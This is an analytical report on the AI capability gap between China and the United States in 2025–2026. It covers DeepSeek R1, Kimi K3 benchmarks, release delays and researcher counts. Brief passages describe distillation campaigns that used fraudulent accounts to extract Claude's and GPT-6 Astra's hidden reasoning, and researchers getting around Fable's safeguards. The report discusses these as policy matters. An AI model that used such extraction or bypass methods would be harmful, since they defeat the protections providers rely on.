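On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind in July 2026, but the index's results have since moved closer to the evaluators' findings. Tom's Hardware reports that by late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Some of that gap comes from new American releases, and some from Artificial Analysis adding tests that Chinese models do worse on, including one of how often a model makes things up.

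## Whether DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi show near-parity

Evaluators put Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind in 2026, but some Chinese releases looked much closer when they came out, including DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The case that *AI 2027* underrates China draws heavily on releases like these.

### DeepSeek R1 and the month after o1

R1 appeared a little over a month after the full version of OpenAI's o1 and, like o1, reasoned through a problem before answering. *U.S. Companies Are Helping China Win the AI Race*, a 2025 article from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, puts the replication at only a month after o1's unveiling. But OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and that gap is about what Epoch AI's index shows.

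R1 unsettled people who had thought America's lead was safe. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had told senior American officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and the article treats R1 as a challenge to that belief. On the index, though, R1's lag was within that four-to-six-month range. OpenAI had also announced o3, o1's successor, a month before R1 came out.

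In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who reviews most major models, lists reasons for the strong reaction to DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released a free, well-designed app that showed users the model's reasoning, while OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own models. R1 also came out just before a group of American releases, and within two weeks it was clear that American companies were still ahead. The method behind reasoning models was new, so a company could still train one cheaply. This last point matters most for the lag, because a follower can catch up more easily when the leader has spent little on a new method.

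### The $6 million claim

Early reports put DeepSeek's training budget at $6 million. Mowshowitz traces the figure to the marginal computing cost of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. He objects that commentators compared this one cost with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks a like-for-like comparison still favours DeepSeek, but by much less.

In its reply to critics, the AI Futures Project says later analysis suggested a real cost closer to $1.6 billion, about 270 times the first figure. The two figures probably measure different things. The project attributes DeepSeek's success to its purchase of many chips just before export controls took effect, so the larger figure seems to include hardware that DeepSeek used for much more than one model. A single training run could still have cost a few million dollars on chips worth far more.

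The dispute matters because the project's forecast of a lasting American lead depends on compute. If $6 million were enough to match OpenAI, hundreds of companies could afford to try, and the American advantage in chips would matter little. If a company first needs a billion dollars' worth of hardware, R1 is compatible with the forecast. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, supported the second view in a 2024 interview, saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

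According to the AI Futures Project, comparisons of R1 with American models from about the same time suggested that the American models offered better performance for the price. The project also expected successes like R1 to be "harder to come by" once the controls were in place, and later Chinese releases test that prediction.

### What Qwen and Kimi K2 added

Alibaba's Qwen3 is evidence that R1 did not depend on one company's well-timed purchase of chips, since Qwen3's reasoning version matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after four months. Other developers have also copied Qwen3's design. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models from a different laboratory than Moonshot, which developed the similarly named K2. Three of the models take their basic dimensions from Qwen3, which the paper calls an established baseline, and two others follow a DeepSeek design.

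This is good evidence that Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, but weaker evidence about the lag. Developers cannot copy the dimensions of closed American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish them.

Moonshot became a third strong company with its Kimi K2 series. CAISI found K2 Thinking, from November 2025, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) lists an updated K2 in September 2025, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. Counting K2 Thinking, Moonshot released five models in under eleven months, with no more than three months between releases.

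Mowshowitz lists ten occasions between R1 and K3 that could have set off another panic about China catching up. DeepSeek accounts for four and Kimi for three. One of the others was the release of OpenAI's GPT-5, which worried people because it seemed weaker than expected. He thinks many of the models were good but none fundamentally changed the race.

### The argument for near-parity

The AI Futures Project says many people thought its scenario underestimated China, but it doesn't name them. The best-known arguments for near-parity are about the gap in general, so they have to be applied to the scenario.

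Those who argue for near-parity mainly dispute the claim that compute decides who is ahead. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", a line that Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind highlighted. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts that days later Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models.

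The strongest version of the near-parity argument, applied to AI 2027, is that a pooled Chinese project would be closer to the American frontier than the scenario allows. R1 was already evidence for this, and K3 strengthens the case, because Moonshot, a start-up working alone, came within four to six months of that frontier on Epoch AI's index. In the scenario, DeepCent is six months behind that summer with almost half of China's AI compute. A national project with many times Moonshot's compute might catch up.

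Some forum writers add that knowledge spreads faster than it did when GPT-4 came out. They think competitors then had to chase rumours about how the leading company had built its models, but now need only weeks to work out how a new result was achieved. Competitors also benefit from knowing that an approach works before they use chips on it.

In AI 2027, the lag grows once AI systems do the research, because OpenBrain has better systems and more chips to run them on. But Chinese companies also use AI in their research. Moonshot AI says in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that an early version of the model did most of its team's work on kernel optimisation in the late stages of development. Kernels are the small programs that run on the chips, and faster ones let a company train more with the same hardware. Moonshot gives no figure for how much this sped up its research.

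Lennart Heim, then head of the compute team at the think tank RAND, accepted much of this argument. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he forecast that China would probably match American model capabilities in 2025, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would matter more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their best models, so a country with fewer chips can still train a competitive one, but has less compute left for serving customers and trying out different approaches.

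Heim's forecast for 2025 was too early, since no Chinese model had matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index by the end of that year. The rest of his argument considerably weakens the case for near-parity. A Chinese company could come within weeks of the frontier in one training run and still fall behind once AI systems do the research, because that research takes far more chips.

Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

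### What Kimi K3 was

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 26 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest DeepSeek model has 1.6 trillion, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. K3's parameters include 896 groups called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card published with the weights, gives 104 billion active parameters. The model can read images and handle about a million tokens at once.

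Moonshot says changes to the architecture, training and data make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning scale into ability. The company has not shown how much of K3's improvement came from these changes rather than from its larger size. scaling01 points to a remark by Michael Truell, head of the programming company Cursor, that implies Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. If that is right, K3 beat a model roughly half its size.

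The table gives K3's scores on a selection of tests from the model card. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 | 67.0 |
| SWE-Marathon (very long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
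| PostTrainBench (training another AI model) | 36.6 | 41.4 | 34.6 | 34.1 | 28.4 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about documents) | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 60.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 | 41.4 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 | 27.1 |

Moonshot AI reported 35 results for K3 at launch. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. On the same tests, K3 beat GPT-5.5 on 30 and lost on two, with two ties and one missing result. Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, and that the gap in user experience was noticeable.

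K3 did best on programming and on tasks that involve searching or using software, and worse on hard questions that a model answers from its own knowledge. It scored six points below Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, though it beat Opus 4.8 on almost every other test, and it was behind GPT-5.5 on CritPt. scaling01 notes that vision and agent tasks make up 24 of Moonshot's 35 tests, and that the list has no cyber tests, no long-document tests and little serious mathematics.

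Some of K3's wins are also less solid than they look. Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8, and this happened on 35% of the SWE-Marathon tasks, where K3 had its largest lead over Fable 5 in the launch results. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot raised Fable 5's score from 84.6 to 88.0 in the model card, which cut K3's lead from 3.7 points to 0.3. Another revision helped K3, raising its score on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, from 37.6 to 41.0 and moving it past Sol and Opus 4.8. K3 also scored almost the same on DeepSWE with neutral software as with Moonshot's own, so tuned software does not explain that result.

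### Independent results for K3

K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, behind Fable 5 and Sol. i-SCOOP's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives its score as 57, and The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* puts this 13 points above K2.6, which Moonshot had released three months earlier. The Business Times' *Chinese startup Moonshot’s powerful new AI model closes gap with US rivals* describes K3 as the first Chinese open-weight model that Artificial Analysis had ranked above Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks.

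K3's best independent result was on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models have built. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives it a rating of 1,678, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,634. If the ratings work like Arena's main ones, voters preferred K3's page to Fable 5's about 56% of the time. K3 did less well on Arena's general text ranking but still finished above Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3's weakest results were in difficult mathematics and hacking. According to scaling01, it scored behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath. It also fell far short of the leading American models on the British and American institutes' cyber tests.

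K3 was not especially cheap either. In the Artificial Analysis tests it cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for Sol, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. The technology specialist Alvin Graylin told the German broadcaster DW that for 98% of customers a small difference in knowledge was not worth paying 10 to 20 times more. The measured difference in cost is much smaller, with Fable 5 costing about three times as much per task as K3 and Sol only about a tenth more. Many people mistook R1's low price for proof that China needed much less compute, and K3's price gives little support to that idea.

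### "A matter of weeks" or six months

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, responded to K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as saying that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, and that the gap was now approaching "a matter of weeks". Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, is more cautious, describing this as something K3 could bring about.

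Others agreed with him to varying degrees. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said America's commanding lead was gone, based mainly on Arena rankings. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* concluded that China had caught up, though Anthropic and OpenAI remained slightly ahead. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon considered K3 at least on par with the best public models, but expected people to find it somewhat less useful in practice than its scores suggested.

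Fedasiuk's estimate is reasonable for the Artificial Analysis index, on which K3 was less than two months behind. But the estimate does not hold for tests on which K3 did worse, including difficult mathematics, where it was at least seven months behind.

Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, and his median guess was six months. He noted that K3 scored between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on an unofficial version of Epoch AI's index, in line with the existing Chinese trend. That was ahead of Google and Meta but behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He also expected K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort.

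Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used a different kind of evidence to estimate a lag of about eight months. He tested how well K3 does mathematics when it has to answer immediately, which mostly reflects the quality of its initial training. K3 scored about halfway between Anthropic's Opus 4, from May 2025, and Opus 4.5, from that November. That result alone would imply a lag of almost eleven months, but he shortened his estimate because K3 has other strengths.

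| Source | Main evidence | K3's lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk | Rankings at launch | "A matter of weeks" |
| Dean Ball, OpenAI | His own programming sessions | 3.5 to 6.5 months |
| Mowshowitz | Benchmarks and early users' reports | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Greenblatt | Mathematics without written reasoning | About 8 months |

Ball's figure is converted from a comparison of models. He wrote that in programming sessions K3 seemed about equal to the best public models of the first quarter of 2026, which ended three and a half months before K3's release. He works for a competitor, but he said that copying from American models could not explain K3's performance, which a rival playing down the model would not say.

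Other critics thought K3's benchmark scores exaggerated its general ability. The researcher Gavin Leech guessed that only about a tenth of its unusually large gains reflected ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks, and that another tenth reflected new ideas. He attributed most of the rest to tuning for tests, shallow learning, cheating on tests and copying from American models. No published measurements support these guesses. Li (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 3* that Chinese officials embraced K3 as proof of home-grown innovation, while some Chinese developers and commentators were far less convinced.

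Together, the replies are more convincing than the claim that China is a few weeks behind, because they draw on a wider range of evidence. Ball's estimate also overlaps with Mowshowitz's, even though the two judged K3 in different ways. K3's results in programming and web design were still close to the frontier, so a customer who wanted a model only for that work could fairly say China had caught up.

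### Why a release makes the gap look small

Release-day lags are usually low points, and they also get the most attention, because that is when people are writing about the model.

Suppose each leading Chinese model has a lag of L months at release, and the next one comes out T months later. The lag then grows from L to L + T between releases, and averages L + T/2. K3's lag on Epoch AI's index was 4.4 months, and Moonshot released it 2.9 months after K2.6. If later models repeated this pattern, the lag would average a little under six months and peak at about seven. Mowshowitz's median guess is close to this average. Strong models from other Chinese companies between these releases would lower the average.

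American companies can also release new models soon after a Chinese one appears. The Axios article on K3 warned that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 might restore some of the American lead. The ARC Prize Foundation published results for Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3's launch and two days before Moonshot published K3's weights. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, seven weeks after K3's launch.

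Chinese companies also kept releasing models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records a preview on 19 July of another flagship, with 2.4 trillion parameters. It was probably Alibaba's, since Mowshowitz mentioned a preview of a new Qwen model at about the same time and thought it might be better than K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 39 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, according to VentureBeat, below the three leading Chinese open-weight models.

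K3 ranked third on that index in July. By late September, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro were at most three points above it, and the best American model was about 12 points ahead of all three.

GLM-5.3 did better in cyber, where K3 had been weak, and came within about four months of the frontier.

Catching up in all areas was likely to take longer. Mowshowitz considered K3 still solidly behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. In July scaling01 extended the Chinese trend on Epoch AI's index and estimated that a Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's level around 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview was announced. Using separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, scaling01 estimated late December 2026. These estimates depend on recent rates of progress continuing, and on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to derive from Anthropic's version of the index.

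A similar rebound had followed R1, and K3 only brought the lag on Epoch AI's index back to almost exactly where R1 had put it eighteen months earlier. This counts against the AI Futures Project's expectation that successes like R1 would become harder, at least up to mid-2026. It also counts against the claim that each new release brings China closer, because the lag's low points had barely changed.

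## Unreleased American models and copying from released ones

Benchmarks and evaluators put Chinese models four to eight months behind in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly compare released models. AI 2027 compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best models, including unreleased ones. Testing the scenario's six-month lag therefore requires an estimate of how long each side has a model before releasing it.

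In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain waits longer over time to release its models. It releases Agent-1 within months of finishing it, once rivals' public models have matched Agent-0. But it keeps Agent-2 in-house, officially because the model is dangerous but mainly to concentrate on its own research.

### How long American models stayed in-house in 2026

The best-documented case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. scaling01, citing Anthropic's documentation, writes that the company's employees could use it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected partners six weeks later, on 7 April. Other customers got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, which scaling01 thinks is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with extra safety training. The two are about equal on Epoch AI's index, at 160 for Fable 5 and an estimated 161 for Mythos Preview, so ordinary customers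 got this level of ability three and a half months after Anthropic's staff. The February model may not have been identical to the one Anthropic announced in April, so the delay could be somewhat different.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to date. In July, scaling01 presumed that OpenAI had already finished training it. OpenAI was certainly using it by 7 August, when Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers on 3 September, so the delay was at least four weeks, and about seven if scaling01 was right.

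The US government caused some delays. According to Fortune (2026), the government temporarily put export controls on Mythos and Fable after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and exposed Mythos's cyber skills. It also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. American companies can submit new models to the White House for a voluntary 30-day review. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot skipped this review for Kimi K3. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the real lag.

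Chinese companies probably hold their models for less time before release than American companies do. Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek released R1 the moment it was viable, and cites an observation that DeepSeek's paper listed problems the company had not had time to fix. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. This suggests shorter testing before release, though companies can run tests without publishing the results.

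The White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs. If that is true, Moonshot was still training K3 after 9 June. It announced the model on 16 July, so the delay between finishing training and announcing K3 was at most about 37 days.

Anthropic also says Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Customers can use a proprietary model but not download it, so this is not evidence of secret models. But outsiders would have little way of knowing if a Chinese company had a much better unreleased model.

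### Adding the head start to the public lag

The lag between the two sides' internal models follows from three quantities:

*Internal lag = public lag + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release*

The table gives low, middle and high estimates in months. The largest Chinese delay is in the low column because the formula subtracts it.

| Term | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
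| Public lag | 4 | 6 | 8 | Benchmarks and evaluators' tests |
| American delay | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview |
| Chinese delay | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Kimi K3's timing |
| Internal lag | 4 | 7.5 | 11.5 | |

The public lag is the best supported of the three estimates because it is based on dozens of models, but different ways of measuring it give results several months apart. The estimate of the American delay is based on two models whose unusual hacking skills made their developers cautious, and ordinary models may be released sooner. The estimate of the Chinese delay is based on one case and a disputed accusation. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the internal lag is more likely to be between five and ten months than at either extreme. AI 2027's six-month lag is a little below the middle of that range.

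The American delay in the formula has to be the delay of the model China has matched. K3 matched GPT-5.4 Pro on Epoch AI's index 4.4 months after GPT-5.4 Pro's release. It did not match Mythos Preview, so adding Mythos Preview's 3.5-month delay to K3's lag would be a mistake. Mythos Preview does give a minimum for the lag, because Anthropic's staff had this better model on 24 February, 4.7 months before K3's launch. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.4 Pro for some time before releasing it. A delay of one month would put K3's lag at 5.4 months, before subtracting any delay by Moonshot in releasing K3.

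The choice of starting date matters much more for a level of ability that China has not yet reached. The table shows the lag from three possible starting dates for Mythos Preview's level to around 7 March 2027, when scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will reach that level.

| When Americans had Mythos-level ability | Months before K3's launch | Months before the projected Chinese match |
|---|---|---|
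| 24 February, Anthropic's staff | 4.7 | 12.4 |
| 7 April, selected partners | 3.3 | 11.0 |
| 9 June, customers, through Fable 5 | 1.2 | 8.9 |

The projection is uncertain by several months in either direction, but the three-and-a-half-month difference between the first and last rows does not depend on it.

### How withheld models make the gap look small

The same formula shows that China can appear to catch up when American companies become more cautious about releasing models. If the internal lag stays at 7.5 months and the Chinese delay at half a month, but American companies start holding models for three and a half months instead of one, the public lag falls from 7 months to 4.5. Anyone following public releases would conclude that China had caught up by two and a half months, although neither side's research had changed speed.

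scaling01 thinks something like this happened in July 2026. In this account, OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the legal position of models with dangerous cyber, biological or chemical skills was unclear. If Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had been available, scaling01 argues, nobody would have been talking about China catching up. Both models were out by early September, and by the end of that month K3 was well behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index's tests, but the prediction held up.

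Withheld models distorted the rankings and score gaps that the claims of parity relied on much more than they distorted lags measured by date. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview on 24 February, K3's lag on Epoch AI's index would have been 4.7 months instead of 4.4.

### What distillation can copy

Releasing a model also lets competitors learn from it. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests and trains its own model on the replies. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies doing it to a competitor's model without permission.

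Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several ways to use a stronger model to train a weaker one. A developer can collect the stronger model's good answers and train its own model to imitate them, or have the stronger model write tens of thousands of practice tasks. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one, which then learns from the scores. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which gave DeepSeek examples of reasoning to train on.

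Distillation works well on common tasks because the stronger model's answers already reflect its expensive training. A developer can ask the stronger model for thousands of examples of a familiar task, such as fixing a program, instead of discovering by trial and error what a good solution looks like.

But the copier learns only from the questions it asked and the other model answered. On an unfamiliar problem, its model depends more on its own initial training, and that is where Ryan Greenblatt found K3 weakest. The answers also don't show how the other company designed and trained its model, so the copier still has to do much of the research for the next one itself.

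A lab that copies from public models also lags by at least the leader's release delay plus the time it needs to collect answers and train on them. If Moonshot's K3 did learn from Fable, the release delay was about 105 days and the copying took at most 37. K3 came out 142 days after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview, and was still not as good.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic published its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. It said three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it said the companies had bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The table also includes figures for Alibaba from a later Anthropic report.

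| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributes to it | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Claude's abilities, to improve Alibaba's Qwen models |

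Anthropic's attribution is fairly specific. It said that request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If accurate, these details are good evidence of who sent the requests, but weaker evidence of what the companies did with the answers, because Anthropic cannot see a rival's training runs and has not published the logs. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the February total, but a small set of well-chosen reasoning examples could still help.

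TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly by publication. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of distillation in a letter seen by Reuters. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reported that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. It quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

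Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ThePrint, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi. It said traffic it attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, issued a memo accusing foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the memo as part of a new round of technology controls. On 22 July Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). At the same time, he defended "legitimate" distillation,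 which makes smaller and more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

Researchers replied that there was no evidence for the claim about K3, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the broader American allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not answer the claim that Chinese companies used fake accounts to get the data.

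OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, accusing Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said the campaign began in July and tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

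The American companies have commercial reasons to make these claims, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for tighter export controls. But two competitors have separately traced campaigns to Moonshot, and Anthropic's description includes details that the named companies could have disputed. Some copying probably took place, but the number of exchanges and accounts cannot show how much it improved the Chinese models.

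### Whether copying explains Kimi K3's uneven results

K3 was close to the best American models in programming but far behind them in hacking. The Decoder argues that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced offensive cyber requests, so answers collected from Claude would contain few examples of such work.

scaling01 had suggested the same test before K3's official cyber results came out. If Chinese laboratories copied on a large scale, their models should be weak in hacking and in dangerous biology and chemistry, where American companies block answers. GLM-5.2 seemed to fit, since it was much further behind on UK AISI's simulated networks than on Z.ai's own programming tests.

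K3 also behaves like Claude in some ways. Mowshowitz cites a user who found that it claimed to be Claude about one time in ten. The researcher Jan Betley reported that K3, like Claude, gives lower odds of an AI bubble bursting when the question is about investing in Anthropic. Similar answers do not prove copying, as International Business Times UK points out, and a model could pick up some of this behavior from Claude conversations posted online.

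Other results fit the explanation less well. On GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, K3 beat Opus and GPT-5.5, according to Mowshowitz. Fable refused most of that test's questions, so K3 is unlikely to have learned the skill from it. K3 was also weak in difficult mathematics, which safety filters don't block. A developer can also leave hacking out of its training, and one user quoted by Mowshowitz believed Z.ai had done this with GLM-5.2.

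Fable also came out five weeks before K3, whose training data reportedly ends in early 2026, so Fable's answers could have affected only the last stage of K3's training. Blocked answers could plausibly explain K3's poor hacking results, but they do not account for its overall pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

### How much of the near-parity would remain

Nobody has measured how well K3 would have done without copying, but Gavin Leech guessed that distillation from Claude supplied 15% of its unusually large benchmark gains. He split this into 3 percentage points for imitating Claude's answers, 5 for Moonshot's own data graded by leading models, and 7 for keeping only the answers those models approved. K3 scored about six points more than K2.6 on Epoch AI's index, though the two scores come from different editions of the index. Fifteen percent of that gain is just under one point, or less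 than a month of progress at the frontier's rate.

Greenblatt's test gives a rough upper limit on how much copying reduced K3's lag. It put K3's initial training almost eleven months behind, while K3's overall lag on Epoch AI's index was 4.4 months. Everything Moonshot did after the initial training might therefore have cut the lag by about six months, and that includes Moonshot's own later training as well as copying.

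Anthropic makes a much larger claim, that stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in chip controls might together secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That figure combines two policies and is a goal for 2028, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of distillation alone.

One to three months seems a reasonable estimate. Adding it to the public lag of four to eight months gives five to eleven. K3 was already more than four months behind on broad measures, even with whatever help it had, so it had little near-parity to lose there. Most of the loss would probably come in programming and agent tasks, which Anthropic says the campaigns targeted. These tasks have a large weight in the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was less than two months behind.

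A partial test began in October 2026, when Anthropic said new defences had cut the data that distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The Chinese laboratories then moved to OpenAI's models, according to anonymous sources. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays a report by The Information that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had relied heavily on Astra's outputs. No public technical evidence confirms this. If it is true, one company's defences mostly push copiers to other companies' models, and copying did not bring parity, since K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in late November.

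A leader that releases little would be much harder to copy. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases nothing stronger than Agent-1 before July 2027, when its American rivals' public models are about six months behind. If DeepCent copied those models and needed another five weeks to collect their answers and train on them, as in K3's case, it would be about seven months behind OpenBrain. In the story, it is two months behind that August because it has stolen Agent-2 and kept a spy inside OpenBrain.

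Anthropic says Chinese laboratories also use American models as tools in their own AI research, which they couldn't do with models kept secret. AI 2027 estimates that stealing Agent-1 could speed up China's research by nearly 50%, which gives a sense of how much such tools could help. Without stolen weights, DeepCent would have to do its research with its own models or with whatever OpenBrain's rivals had released.

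## Chinese AI researchers and what they can make up for

A Chinese company that cannot steal a leading model or copy a public one has to rely on its own researchers. Some critics of *AI 2027* think these researchers would be enough, because China trains so many that better ideas could make up for having fewer chips. The AI Futures Project calls this a fair concern but disagrees. Whether the critics are right depends on how many top researchers work in China and how well extra researchers can replace compute.

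### Where top researchers study and work

The best-known counts of top AI researchers are based on who publishes at NeurIPS, one of the field's most selective conferences. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the now-closed think tank MacroPolo, treats these researchers as roughly the top 20% of the field and uses the country of their first degree as a stand-in for country of origin. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made a similar count for the 2025 conference. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that they traced the careers of more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors, using histories that researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission site.

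The table combines these counts, with a range in the 2022 column where MacroPolo and Carnegie China differ. The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The later figures in the last row come from InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), a Greek report on the Carnegie China study.

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
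|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China's share of the workforce rose from 27% to about 40% between 2022 and 2025. Chinese universities educated more of the authors, and more of their graduates worked in China. Either change alone would have raised the share to about 32%.

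The United States' share of NeurIPS authors fell, but the number working there almost certainly rose, because the conference accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If papers had about as many authors in both years, the number working in the United States grew by about 60%, while the number in China more than tripled.

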